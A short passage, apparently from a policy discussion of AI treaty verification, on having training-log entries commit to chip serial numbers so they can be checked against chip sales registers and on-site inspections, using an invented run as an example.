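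Company records look useful only as a first stage for checking declared work. An inexpensive way to connect them to the rest of a treaty would be for each log entry to commit to the serial numbers of the chips that did the work. For the invented run, the list would contain 4,096 numbers. Comparing it with a register of chip sales would show that 5,904 of the trainer's 10,000 chips appeared in no record. The serial numbers would also reveal when two jobs claimed the same chip at the same hour. The trainer could still list idle chips in place of busy ones, so somebody would have to visit the data centre to check.
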